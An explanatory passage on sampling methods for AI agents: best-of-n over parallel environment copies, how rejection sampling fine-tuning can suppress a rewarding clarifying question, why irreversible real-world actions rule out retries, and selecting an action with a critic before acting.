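Best-of-n for an agent means running the whole task n times and keeping the best trajectory. This works when each attempt can have its own copy of the environment. For example, a coding agent can write 16 patches in 16 copies of a project and submit the one that passes the most tests. The best patch still works even if it came from a lucky sequence of test results.

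Rejection sampling fine-tuning has a different problem, which is that it teaches the model to repeat choices that succeeded by luck. Suppose a program runs four conversations about resetting a device, each with a new simulated user, and keeps the one with the highest reward. A correct guess earns 1, and asking a question earns 0.9. The reference model asks in 10 per cent of conversations, but only 2.8 per cent of the kept conversations contain the question. Fine-tuning on them makes the model ask less, although asking earns more on average. Policy gradients avoid this mistake because they also count the failed guesses. Rejection sampling can avoid it by running several conversations after each first reply and comparing the replies' average rewards.

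That remedy requires returning to an earlier state, as VinePPO does. A developer can copy a folder or restart a simulated user, but can't make a real customer forget the last reply. Emails and payments are also hard to take back. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a file, running 16 attempts in the real environment raises the chance of at least one such mistake to 15 per cent.

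For such tasks, the program has to select before it acts. It can sample several replies or tool calls, estimate the outcome of each, and carry out only the best one. The estimates have to come from a critic that predicts final outcomes or from simulated continuations, because an ordinary reward model for single replies would again reject the clarifying question. With nine continuations for each of 16 candidates, choosing one reply would take 144 simulated conversations, and the choice could still be wrong if the simulation were inaccurate.
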